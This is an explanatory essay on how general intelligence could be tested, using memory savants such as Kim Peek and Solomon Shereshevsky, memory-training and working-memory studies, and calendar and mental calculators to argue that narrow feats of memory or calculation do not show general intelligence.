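# Testing for general intelligence: why exceptional memory or calculation is not enough

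## What is being asked, and what would count as a test?

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists now try to do the same in machines, but neither field has settled exactly what the term covers. Measuring it is difficult partly because an exceptional result at one task can come from a much narrower ability. Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant* reports that Kim Peek knew about 9,000 books by heart, yet could not button his clothes or manage daily chores. A pocket calculator beats every human at long multiplication but can do nothing outside arithmetic. What would a person or a machine have to do, beyond such feats, to show general intelligence?

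A savant skill is one outstanding ability in a person or system whose other abilities are far weaker. The term comes from medicine. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) describe savant syndrome as a remarkable talent in someone who also has a developmental condition such as autism, and reserve the word "prodigious" for skills beyond those of the general population. When applied to machines, the term describes only a very uneven set of abilities, not a diagnosis.

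Psychologists have two more terms for abilities that a savant skill may leave out. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems without relying on stored knowledge. It is typically measured with nonverbal puzzles that require working out a rule from examples (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 mentally has to keep 60 in mind while working out 42, and then add the two. A person may have a large store of facts but little working memory, or the reverse.

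### Procedure, comparison group and pass mark

An operational test has a stated procedure and pass mark, so that two observers would reach the same verdict. The word "operational" goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who argued in 1927 that scientists should tie each concept to the operations by which they measure it. He had learned the need for this in his own laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly a hundred times greater than anyone before him, and all the existing gauges failed, so he had to devise new ones to measure the pressure he had reached.

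Psychologists soon took up the idea. Verhaegh (2020), in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, describes how Stanley Stevens called in 1935 for definitions in terms of "public and repeatable" operations, and notes that most psychology textbooks still teach students to define their variables this way. Few psychologists now accept the more radical doctrine that a concept means nothing beyond the operations, and the practice doesn't require it. A doctor can use a thermometer and a fixed threshold to diagnose fever without believing that fever is nothing more than a thermometer reading.

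Reverse digit span, a common part of IQ tests, shows what an operational test has to specify. In a 2015 mailing-list thread, *What would an IQ of 500 or 1000 look like?*, a contributor named David described the basic procedure, in which the test-taker receives digits one per second and repeats them in reverse order. To run the test, the examiner also has to know whether to speak the digits or show them, how many attempts to allow, and whether the test-taker may write anything down.

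A score of seven digits on a memory test means little by itself. It needs a comparison group, such as healthy adults of the same age, and a pass mark, such as a longer span than 95% of that group. The choice of group matters. IQ tests compare people with other people, so by construction about half of those tested fall below the middle. Compared with chimpanzees, though, nearly every adult human is extraordinarily good at learning unfamiliar things. A test that separates one human from another may therefore provide very little evidence about what separates humans from other animals, or a general machine from a specialised one.

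### Passing by the wrong means

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot be present without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of Nellie the elephant. If every elephant has a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for Nellie to be an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for her to have a trunk. But having a trunk does not prove that she is an elephant, since a toy can have one too.

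Passing a test is necessary for general intelligence if every generally intelligent agent could pass it, so a failure would rule the candidate out. Passing is sufficient if only generally intelligent agents could do it. Reciting whole books is not necessary, because hardly anyone can do it. Buttoning a shirt is not necessary either, because a paralysed person with an excellent mind cannot do it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper drafted in February 2026, applies this distinction to machines, arguing that an error on a seemingly obvious task does not, on its own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assumptions about abilities outside the test.

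Sufficiency is harder to secure, because a candidate may pass in a way the designer never had in mind. With digit span, for example, Hal Finney (1999) pointed out in *Re: Intelligence, IE, and SI*, a message to the Extropians email list, that anyone with pencil and paper can "remember" a sequence of almost any length. The usual scoring formula would then turn a huge score on this one part of the test into a higher overall IQ. Finney thought this absurd, because a person who can write down hundreds of digits and read them back is quite ordinary.

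Forbidding paper does not rule out every way to pass a memory test without the ability it is meant to measure. Hughes and colleagues note that memory athletes can memorise thousands of digits of pi with mnemonic techniques, and that the best rely on thousands of hours of practice. They have acquired a skill, but their score does not indicate what it would in someone who had never trained. And if the examiner uses the same lists every time, a test-taker can learn the answers beforehand and hold nothing in working memory. In both cases, two observers would agree that the candidate had passed. An operational test ensures that agreement, but it does not ensure that they have measured the right thing.

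Which means are wrong also depends on what one wants to measure. Skye Howard (1999), replying to Finney, suggested that a person's IQ when using a computer might reasonably measure that person as an "advanced individual". Finney had already granted that such a person is effectively more intelligent than an unaided one, but he objected that a formula designed to assess brains gives a misleading number when applied to brains plus equipment. If the aim is to find out what a worker can get done, the worker should be allowed to use the notebook.

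Billy Brown (1999), whose draft essay had started the exchange, went further. He argued that tests of such simple abilities have little to do with intelligence and are useful only because their scores happen to correlate with it in humans. Someone who could memorise thousands of numbers but was otherwise average would be "a curiosity". This explains why digit span works tolerably well in a clinic but badly as a test for machines. Psychologists have checked what tends to accompany a long digit span in large numbers of people, but the same would have to be checked separately for a calculator or a computer program.

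### Why the wording matters

People who forecast when AI will become general need an event that somebody can check. Suppose one forecaster expects it by 2030 and another by 2050. If the first means a machine that passes a fixed set of examinations, and the second means a machine that can learn any office job as quickly as a new employee, they could both be right. If neither has stated a test procedure and a pass mark, both can claim to be right whatever happens, and no one will find out whose judgement deserved more trust.

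A definition of intelligence is useful here only if it is clear enough for someone to build a test from it, and many well-known definitions are too vague for that.

### Seventy-one informal definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They vary widely. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking". Alfred Binet, who helped to create the first modern intelligence test, emphasized judgement, or practical good sense. A statement signed by 52 experts describes a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly from experience. Other definitions concern adaptation to the environment, and a few tie intelligence to what a particular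 culture values.

Peek and the calculator are useful cases for checking these definitions. Peek, who had memorized 9,000 books, would score very well on the second half of V. A. C. Henmon's definition, "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". The calculator meets Marvin Minsky's, "the ability to solve hard problems", unless one adds for whom the problems must be hard. W. V. Bingham wrote of an organism's ability to solve new problems, which seems to exclude a machine that only does arithmetic, but the calculator can correctly multiply two long numbers that nobody has entered before, and that is also a new problem. Bingham presumably meant a new kind of problem, so a test based on his definition would need a way to tell a new kind of problem from a new instance of a familiar kind.

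Definitions based on learning exclude the calculator more easily. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Roger Schank said that it means getting better over time. A calculator does not improve with use. These definitions are harder to apply, however, because an examiner has to know what the candidate could do at the start and observe it more than once.

Most of the AI researchers in the collection wrote about goals and environments rather than human faculties such as judgement or imagination. David Fogel wrote that an intelligent system produces adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang added that the system must work with limited resources, a requirement that would count against a program that succeeds only by trying every possibility.

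Legg and Hutter accept that no definition is objectively the correct one, but think that many of the 71 definitions, "suitably interpreted", say the same thing in different words. They identify three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these by equating intelligence with how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

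This definition is better at excluding savant skills because it requires breadth, and the calculator succeeds in only one environment. But the 71 definitions may not agree as closely as Legg and Hutter suggest. Arthur Jensen describes intelligence as a general factor running through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi says it is not a single ability at all, and even a charitable reading can't make these views the same. Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't specify which environments to include, how many would be enough, or how to weigh success in one against failure in another. They answer these questions mathematically in a separate measure, universal intelligence.

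Later writers have not agreed on a definition either. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, say that a widely accepted definition is difficult to achieve, for both people and AI. *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014) attributes much of the difficulty to confusion between the rough definition that research starts with and the precise one that a successful theory can supply later. If that is right, the informal definitions are good enough to start an investigation, but it would be a mistake to expect them to decide a borderline case.

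### Intelligence as what the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence much more bluntly, writing in the magazine *The New Republic* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." His essay, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, based this definition on observations that people differ greatly in their scores, cannot change those scores much by trying harder, and rank in roughly the same order on a second test. There was therefore something stable to measure. Boring called his definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. Legg and Hutter's collection includes the remark in slightly different words and without this context, which makes it sound circular.

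Boring also warned against treating a test score as a description of the whole mind. He compared intelligence to power in the physicist's sense and each special ability to a machine that uses the power, and he thought it foolish to consider the power without the machine. The US Army had employed competent surgeons who scored low on its intelligence tests, and no one doubted their value, because they had the knowledge and skill that surgery requires. He concluded that a test of pure intelligence does not exist, since intelligence appears only through some special ability.

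An obvious objection is that different tests would then define different intelligences. Bridgman held this view about measurement in general. He argued that two sets of operations give two concepts, and that scientists may use one name for both only where the results agree. Boring could reply that the results do approximately agree for humans, but he acknowledged that he could not say the same for other creatures. A maze or a puzzle box measures some special ability in an animal, and he refused to call it an intelligence test unless observed correlations connected it with intelligence. The same caution applies to any machine that takes a test written for people.

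The remark still has defenders. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, note that psychology students learn early to regard it as silly. They argue that an overall IQ score may be an index like the Dow Jones average, a weighted sum of separate things with no single cause. If so, the score measures whatever the test designers include, and the best contents are those that best predict something of interest, such as success at school or work. On this view, whether to include book recall or long multiplication is a practical decision that could differ between societies.

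### An argument on the mailing lists

Some of the most direct discussion of these problems took place outside universities, on the Extropians list. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities with technology, so they had a practical reason to ask what "smarter" would mean. Robin Hanson (1996), in *What is Intelligence?*, doubted that there was any special central quality to improve, and suggested that being smart might be mostly a matter of what one knows and how fast one thinks. In January 1997 Eric Watt Forste called it laughable to express general intelligence as a single number. He compared it to putting a value on a whole barter economy, which has no prices to add up.

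Brown's 1999 essay proposed something close to an operational test. He imagined a bar graph of mental abilities and defined intelligence as the total of the bars. An entity whose total fell within the human range would have human-equivalent intelligence, and one whose total was well above it would be transhuman. In a simple sum, however, one extreme savant skill can make up for many missing abilities, so a sufficiently powerful calculator would qualify. Brown wanted to weight the abilities by importance, which reduces the problem, but he described the weights as subjective, and two observers with different weights could reach different verdicts.

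Finney also pointed out that a candidate cannot score more than 100 per cent on an ordinary test, and that even on an open-ended one nobody could say how much better a performance has to be to earn an IQ of 400 instead of 350. Bridgman had the same problem with his gauges. Brown largely agreed, and added that an enhanced human and an AI could both score 500 without being equals, because the AI's strengths and weaknesses would probably be much more extreme. Two years later, Brian Phillips (2001) told the list that anyone who wanted to become "quantifiably smarter" would first need tests with predictive power. When the successor list returned to the subject in 2015, David was still hoping for a test that would work for both humans and non-humans.

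## Does an exceptional memory make a person generally intelligent?

People might expect someone with an exceptional memory to be exceptionally intelligent, because most people think of a good memory as part of being clever, and IQ tests include memory tasks such as digit span. The strong version of this idea is that an exceptional memory is sufficient for general intelligence. A single well-documented exception would refute it. The weak version is that people with exceptional memories are more likely than others to be generally intelligent. Testing this requires studies of groups, because a few famous cases may be unrepresentative.

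### Kim Peek

Peek could read a page in eight to ten seconds, and his knowledge covered at least 15 subjects, including history, film, Shakespeare, the Bible and US zip codes. According to the Mail & Guardian, he read Tom Clancy's novel *The Hunt for Red October* in just over an hour, and when someone asked him four months later for the Russian radio operator's name, he quoted the whole passage. The 9,000-book figure dates from the mid-2000s. Deseret News' *The world's smartest man lived in the Salt Lake City library* puts his lifetime total at about 12,000.

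In 1988 psychologists gave Peek an IQ test. He scored 87 overall, lower than about 80% of people. But Scientific American reports that some of his subtest scores were in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability, and the psychologists concluded that the overall score was not a valid description of his ability. Someone who scored slightly below average on every subtest could have the same IQ but very different abilities. Peek's overall score hides his best abilities, whereas one very tall bar could inflate the total in Brown's bar graph.

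Peek had great difficulty with abstraction. When his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair to lower his voice box. He also could not explain many common proverbs. Knowing the words of "a stitch in time saves nine" by heart does not help a person explain its general point, which is to deal with problems early. The proverbs are better evidence about his intelligence than his well-known trouble with buttons, because his malformed cerebellum may account for his poor coordination.

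According to Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen, who wrote the Scientific American article, he also understood much of what he had memorised, which they call unusual among savants. He could often name the composer of a piece he had never heard by judging its style, which he could not have done by recall alone. He made puns, and he began learning the piano at about the age of 50. These are observations by people who knew and admired him, and a controlled test might have shown how often he guessed wrong. Still, they suggest that a huge store of facts can support some real thinking within the fields it covers.

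Peek's case shows that an exceptional memory does not always make a person generally intelligent. He had one of the largest memories on record, but he could not do some kinds of reasoning that most adults find easy. This doesn't mean that his memory caused the difficulty. He also lacked a corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that normally connects the two halves of the brain, and researchers could not tie that abnormality to any particular strength or weakness.

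### Solomon Shereshevsky

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria thought that an exceptional memory could interfere with reasoning. He based this on some thirty years of studying Solomon Shereshevsky, a newspaper writer who became a professional memory performer. According to *Do Synesthetes Have a General Advantage in Visual Search and Episodic Memory?*, Shereshevsky could learn a table of 50 digits in a few minutes and remember it years later. Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues (2018) report in *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* that he recalled a long list of words and a long equation just as accurately after 12 and 16 years.

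Shereshevsky had synaesthesia, in which stimulating one sense involuntarily produces a sensation in another. He described the voice of one of Luria's colleagues as "crumbly" and yellow. Luria explains in *The Making of Mind* that each word Shereshevsky heard also turned at once into a picture of the thing it named. To learn a list, he placed the pictures along a street he knew and imagined walking down it. He could recite the list backwards by starting from the other end, and if Luria gave him a word from the middle, he could find its picture and look at what stood on either side.

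The same mental images made it hard for Shereshevsky to read. When he read that a man was leaning against a tree, he pictured a big linden with woods all around. The sentence then said the man was looking into a shop window, so Shereshevsky had to start again and picture a street. If someone read to him quickly, the images collided and he lost the meaning. Poetry was worse, because each figure of speech produced an image that clashed with the others. Abstract words gave him no usable image, and when he tried to picture "nothing," he saw something.

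*Re: The Mind of a Mnemonist*, a message in a university course archive that summarises Luria's book about Shereshevsky, describes a table of numbers that Luria gave him. The first row was 1 2 3 4, the second was 2 3 4 5, and so on. Shereshevsky memorised it digit by digit without noticing any order. Most people would see the pattern and remember only that each row starts one higher than the last. They would have less to remember and could also write down the next row, which someone who has only memorised the digits cannot do. Having a limited memory gives most people a reason to look for such rules, and Shereshevsky had much less need of them.

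Shereshevsky's imagery sometimes helped him reason. Luria found that when he could picture everything in a problem, he solved it better and faster than people with normal memories, and that he noticed contradictions in stories that the writers had missed. He had difficulty only with material that he could not picture, or whose general sense mattered more than its details.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to his memory. Luria called the book "romantic science" and set out in it to deduce a man's other traits from a single dominant one, a method that makes it easy to attribute everything to memory. The New York Review of Books treated Shereshevsky's very concrete thinking as a second peculiarity alongside his retention. Fornazzari and colleagues suggest that he may have had undiagnosed autism, which could account for both, although a diagnosis from old case notes is speculative. The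 record is also in doubt. *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, a thread on a memory forum, quotes an article reporting that Shereshevsky's own account disagrees with Luria's about when they met and how old he was. The article adds that he had specialised in short satirical pieces. Satire usually depends on saying one thing and meaning another, so his trouble with figurative language is unlikely to have been total.

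### People who remember nearly every day of their lives

In 2006 the neurobiologists Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a woman, later identified as Jill Price, who could say what she had done on almost any date since she was 14. Her ability is now known as highly superior autobiographical memory. Fewer than 100 people had been diagnosed with it by 2021. They don't usually rely on any technique, and when they hear a date, they remember the day involuntarily.

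This kind of memory is narrow. When Price closed her eyes after several hours with two interviewers, she could not say what they were wearing. She did poorly on some standard memory tests, had been an average pupil at school, and could not use her memory to learn her lessons. She also had difficulty with executive functions, the mental processes people use to plan and to control their attention.

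Price was only one person, but later group studies had similar results. In 2012, Aurora LePort and colleagues compared 11 people with superior autobiographical memory to matched controls. The 11 were far better at recalling personal and public events and their dates, but performed about as well as the controls on most standard laboratory memory tests. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested whether such people are less prone to false memories. In one task, participants studied lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", that left out the obvious word "sleep". People with superior autobiographical memory wrongly remembered the missing word about as often as the other participants.

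These results weaken the case for treating memory as a sign of general intelligence, because someone who remembers one kind of information exceptionally well may not have a good memory in general. Price would have ranked among the best in the world on a test that asked only about dates, but her memory would have seemed ordinary on a test that used lists of unrelated words.

### Learning to memorise

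An ordinary person can also acquire an exceptional memory for certain material. The best-known technique is the method of loci, or memory palace, which Greek and Roman orators used to learn their speeches. It resembles what Shereshevsky did with his street. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025) describes how the learner chooses a familiar space with distinct locations, such as the route from the front door to the kitchen, then forms a vivid and preferably odd image of each item and puts it in one of the locations. If the list begins with bread, a candle and an umbrella, the learner might imagine a giant loaf blocking the door, a candle burning in a shoe on the stairs, and an umbrella sitting at the kitchen table. The learner recalls the list by mentally walking the route, which also gives the order of the items, usually the hardest part to remember.

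Ondřej combined the experiments that compared this method with plain rehearsal, meaning repetition without any memory aid. When people recalled a list in order immediately afterwards, the method's advantage was *d* = 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.25. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.88 means that the average user of the method does better than about 81% of those who rehearse. This is a large effect, but Ondřej rates the quality of the evidence as low to very low, mainly because many of the experiments had a high risk of bias. The participants were also mostly university students. An earlier meta-analysis found a smaller advantage, 0.65, so the exact size is uncertain.

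Practice can raise a score much further. Around 1980 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson asked a student, known as S.F., to practise digit span for about an hour at a time, several days a week. His memory and intelligence were average for a student. The experimenter read digits aloud at one per second, and whenever S.F. repeated a sequence correctly, the next one was a digit longer. His span rose from about seven digits to 79 after some 230 hours of practice over at least a year and a half.

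S.F. was a keen runner, and he had learned to hear short groups of digits as race times. The digits 3, 4, 9 and 2 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He remembered one familiar time instead of four unconnected digits, and then arranged the times into larger groups. To find out what had changed, Chase and Ericsson tested him with letters after about three months of practice. His span fell back to about six consonants, because he couldn't turn letters into race times and his working memory was no larger than before he started.

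S.F. would at first have failed a test that required a longer memory span than 95% of healthy adults have. After training, he would have passed it easily, although his intelligence had not changed. Switching from digits to letters revealed this in a single session, because the task still placed the same demand on working memory but no longer used the material he had trained on.

### Why do the best memory athletes have high IQs?

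S.F. and Peek count against the strong version of the idea, but the weak version has better evidence. For *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* (2017), Müller, Konrad and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people from the top 50 of the world ranking in memory sports. Such athletes can learn 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake. They did so well on a test of fluid reasoning that the researchers looked for controls of the same age, sex and IQ, but with no memory training, among gifted students and members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs.

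This is probably not a coincidence. Memory training may make people more intelligent. Or people who were already intelligent may be more likely to become top memory athletes and end up in such a study, just as tall people are more likely to become professional basketball players. Memory competitions probably attract people who enjoy mental challenges and have done well at them before. Those who reach the top 50 have also had to invent and refine elaborate systems of images, which may be easier for people who reason well. Finally, the athletes in this study volunteered, and research volunteers are seldom typical.

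The evidence for the first possibility is poor. In *Mental-Imagery-Based Mnemonic Training*, Luan, Kawasaki and colleagues (2022) taught Chinese schoolchildren to memorise by forming mental images over an eight-day course. In their second experiment, 54 twelve-year-olds took tests before and after either the course or an equivalent period without it. The trained children became better at recalling invented words after a 15-minute delay, but did no better on Raven's matrices, a common test of fluid intelligence that involves finding the missing piece of a pattern. A smaller experiment also found no benefit for digit span, arithmetic or mental rotation, although the gain in long-term memory lasted for up to a year. Memory champions train for far longer than eight days, and a small sample could miss a modest improvement. But S.F., who practised for hundreds of hours, could not even apply his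 skill to letters.

Selection also explains why other groups of memorisers differ. In 2003 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported on ten people with superior memories, most of them competitors at the World Memory Championships, and concluded that exceptional intellectual ability did not explain their performance. Nearly all of the memorisers used the method of loci. If training on this scale raised intelligence substantially, it should have done so in both groups.

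People can also reason as well as the memory champions without having anything like their memory. Müller and colleagues gave their 23 high-IQ controls a standard memory test and planned to exclude anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, in case some were natural memorisers. None scored that high. Only about 2% of the general population do, so this is unsurprising and does not show that the controls had merely average memories. The champions all attributed their skill to deliberate training.

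Selection seems the most likely explanation, though proving it would require testing people before they took up the sport and following them for years. If it is the explanation, part of the weak version is still true. Good reasoners would be more likely to become champions, so learning that a stranger is a memory champion would be a reason to expect a high IQ. That inference would not work for Peek, who never went through that selection.

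### Working memory and fluid intelligence

Working memory is much more closely related to intelligence than the ability to memorize books or dates is. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) describe an early clue from digit span tests. Repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to general test performance as repeating them forwards. Both tasks require holding the digits in mind, but only the backward one requires reordering them, so processing seems to matter more than storage.

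A meta-analysis of 86 samples that Hagemann and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Other researchers used several tests of each ability and estimated how closely the underlying abilities are related after removing the errors peculiar to each test. They found a correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence of 0.72 in one analysis and 0.85 in another. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 23%, 52% and 72% for these three figures. Some of the higher correlations may be exaggerated because certain studies put arithmetic into both the memory tests and the reasoning tests, so people who are good at arithmetic would do well on both.

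Figures like these led some psychologists to suggest that fluid intelligence is little more than working memory. If so, people who enlarge their working memory should become better at reasoning. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported such an improvement. Their participants trained for about 25 minutes a day on the dual n-back, a task in which a person watches a series of positions on a screen while listening to a series of letters, and responds whenever the current position or letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The number of steps increases as the trainee improves. After 8 to 19 days the trainees had gained more on tests of fluid intelligence than people who had not trained, and those who trained longest gained most.

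The control group had done nothing between the two tests, so the trainees may simply have been more motivated the second time. Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, therefore added a group that trained just as hard at tracking several moving objects on a screen. Twenty people practised the dual n-back for about 40 minutes a day over 20 sessions, 19 practised tracking, and 19 did not train. Before the training, people who did better at the n-back also tended to do better on Raven's matrices, with a correlation of 0.50, so it seemed plausible that n-back training would improve Raven's scores.

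The n-back group's average score on the trained task rose from 1.09 to 2.60 on a measure of how well people distinguish matches from non-matches. Its average on Raven's matrices barely changed, from 13.3 to 13.2 out of 17. On another set of matrix puzzles, the tracking group improved more than the n-back group. The groups were small and had an average IQ of around 120, so the experiment might have missed a slight benefit, or one that occurs only in people with weaker working memories. But it did find both the correlation and the lack of transfer in the same people.

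*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) pooled many training experiments on healthy young and middle-aged adults. Most of the experiments trained working memory, though some trained other abilities as well. The results depended heavily on how closely the test resembled the training.

| What the test measured | Comparisons | People | Average gain over controls, in standard deviations |
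|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on a task very similar to the trained one | 18 | 1,521 | 1.14 |
| Working memory, on a different kind of task | 52 | 3,737 | 0.18 |
| Fluid intelligence | 33 | 2,729 | 0.007 |

The gain in fluid intelligence from working memory training is indistinguishable from zero. Experiments with larger gains in working memory did not produce reliably larger gains in fluid intelligence, and longer training did not detectably increase the effect on working memory.

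### How a strong correlation can exist without transfer

A correlation describes differences between people, so it may not predict what happens when one person trains. Training can raise a score without improving the ability that the score normally reflects, just as holding a thermometer under a hot tap raises the reading without causing a fever. Much of the improvement on the n-back seems to be of this kind. The trainees learn what to expect and find tricks for that particular task, as S.F. did with his race times, which would explain why a gain of 1.14 standard deviations falls to 0.18 when the task changes.

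The remaining 0.18 may be a real but small improvement in working memory. Rodas and colleagues suggest it is too small to make a noticeable difference to fluid intelligence, and a rough calculation supports them. If the whole correlation of 0.48 existed because working memory causes fluid intelligence, raising working memory by 0.18 standard deviations would raise fluid intelligence by 0.48 × 0.18, or about 0.09 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from −0.105 to 0.118, so a benefit of that size cannot be ruled out. With the higher correlation of 0.72, the predicted benefit would be 0.13, slightly above the interval. The meta-analysis is strong evidence that existing training programs do not make healthy adults noticeably more intelligent. Because no one has managed to produce a large increase in working memory, it is much weaker evidence about what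 such an increase would do.

Working memory and fluid intelligence might also correlate because both depend on something else. Hagemann and colleagues mention motivation as one candidate, since an unmotivated person won't look for a good strategy and will do badly on both kinds of test. Control of attention could be another. If so, improving someone's working memory would do little for their reasoning, just as buying a bigger house does not raise a person's salary, even though people with high salaries tend to have bigger houses.

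Hagemann and colleagues tested whether working memory has a causal effect on problem solving by trying to reduce it. They had 60 people solve difficult Raven's matrices while doing one of four other tasks, each designed to occupy a particular part of working memory. People solved fewer puzzles when the second task occupied the central executive, the part that directs attention and controls processing, and this interference explained 15% of the variation in their scores. In a second experiment, the same interference explained 40% of the variation on working memory tests. People therefore use working memory to solve unfamiliar problems, and would do worse with less of it. But the much smaller effect on the matrices suggests that solving them also takes something else. A person has to keep the parts of the pattern in mind and also find the rule that connects them. Shereshevsky failed to find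 the rule in a table of consecutive numbers.

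## Does exceptional calculation make a person generally intelligent?

Calculation looks like better evidence of general intelligence than memory does. Nobody can memorise the answer to every possible sum, so a person who calculates has to apply rules to unfamiliar numbers, whereas Shereshevsky missed the rule in his table. The strength of the evidence depends on how much reasoning the rules require. Calendar calculation, naming the weekday of any given date, is a convenient case to check because it is one of the most characteristic savant skills and the whole method fits into a few lines.

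### Finding the weekday of a date

Weekdays repeat every seven days, so only the remainder after dividing the number of days by seven matters. An ordinary year has 365 days, or 52 weeks and one day. A date therefore moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Months work in the same way. In an ordinary year, 181 days come before 1 July, which is 25 weeks and six days, so July's number is 6. Anyone using the method has to memorise a number like this for each month.

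To find the day of the week for a date in the 1900s, one adds the day of the month, a fixed number for the month, the last two digits of the year, and the number of leap years since 1900. For 31 July 1914 these are 31, 6, 14 and 3 (the leap years were 1904, 1908 and 1912). The total is 54, and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, which is Friday if Sunday counts as 0. For January and February dates in a leap year, one subtracts 1. For dates in other centuries, one adds another fixed number, such as 6 for the 2000s.

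Whoever devised this rule had to understand the calendar well, but using it takes only addition and division. A person can get the right answer without knowing why July's number is 6.

Hughes and colleagues tested how quickly people can learn to work out the weekday of a date. In an online session of about 35 minutes, they taught several shortcuts for the year 2015 to 35 adults who had neither autism nor a savant skill. One shortcut was that January and October follow the same pattern, so 8 January and 8 October fall on the same weekday. The adults then got about 75% of the test dates right, compared with about 14% expected from guessing. This average is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded a few people who scored below chance. The beginners also needed more than ten seconds per date and knew only one year, while experts are much faster and cover far more years. Still, the basic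 reasoning is not especially difficult.

### Calculators of very different general ability

Some expert calculators reason exceptionally well. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) describes Y.V., a 30-year-old man with postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science, who could name the weekdays of up to 93 dates in a minute. He is not autistic, and he can explain his method, which takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date. If a date is remote, he first converts it to a more familiar one. For example, he turned 26 August 2238 into 26 August 1838, which works because the calendar repeats every 400 years. He answered 97% of true-or-false questions correctly for dates near the present and 77% for remote dates, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

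Y.V. scored 157 on a computerised version of Raven's matrices. Minati and Sigala describe this as 15 standard deviations above the average of 98.4, which must be a slip, since IQ scales usually have a standard deviation of 15 points. That would put him about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, a score that only about one person in 20,000 reaches. Minati and Sigala do not say which group the test's norms came from, and the group would have to be enormous to measure such an extreme score accurately. Y.V. is probably an excellent reasoner, but the exact figure should not be taken seriously.

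Other people calculate dates despite a low level of general ability. Young (1995), in *Savant syndrome*, timed nine calendar savants on different kinds of dates. They knew many of the calendar's regularities, including that there are only 14 yearly calendars, because 1 January can fall on any of seven weekdays in either a leap year or an ordinary one. But they applied their strategies rigidly, even when a change would have helped, and each could manage only a limited range of dates. All nine had spent a great deal of time studying calendars, and Young concluded that they relied on this stored knowledge rather than a mathematical formula. Heavey (1997) found that ten calendar savants remembered more calendar-related items than people of the same age, verbal IQ and diagnosis, but did no better with general material. Their memory was specialised, like that of S.F., who could not transfer his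 digit span to letters.

A savant can score low on one intelligence test and much higher on another. Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, describe F.C., an autistic man who correctly named the weekday for 18 out of 20 dates between 1993 and 2031. His IQ was 68 on the Wechsler scale, a broad set of tests that includes vocabulary and general knowledge. Only about 2% of people score that low. Yet on Raven's matrices he was at the 95th percentile. That result may be inflated, because the test's norms dated from 1985 and average scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. On the Wechsler scale's own matrix puzzles he scored 11, where the average is 10. F.C. is therefore a poor example of a calculator who cannot reason, even though he has considerable difficulty with language and does repetitive work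 in an establishment for disabled people.

Shakuntala Devi (1929–2013), an Indian stage performer known as the "human computer", had no developmental condition. At a demonstration in 1988, the psychologist Arthur Jensen gave her two problems, and she answered both almost before his wife could start the stopwatch. One was the cube root of 61,629,875. Magnusson (2016), in *Shakuntala Devi*, shows how easy this is for someone who knows that the answer is a whole number. The cube ends in 5, so its root also ends in 5. The cube of 400 is 64,000,000, which is only a little larger, so the root must be just below 400, which makes it 395.

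In 1977 Devi had found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds. This was much harder, but it also depended on knowing that the answer was a whole number. In Magnusson's reconstruction, the last four digits of the 201-digit number determine the last four digits of the nine-digit answer. The first six digits and memorised logarithms give the rest, and the 191 digits in between don't matter. Devi never revealed her method, so she may have done it differently. Magnusson still considers it a formidable feat, because she would have had to get every step right in so little time.

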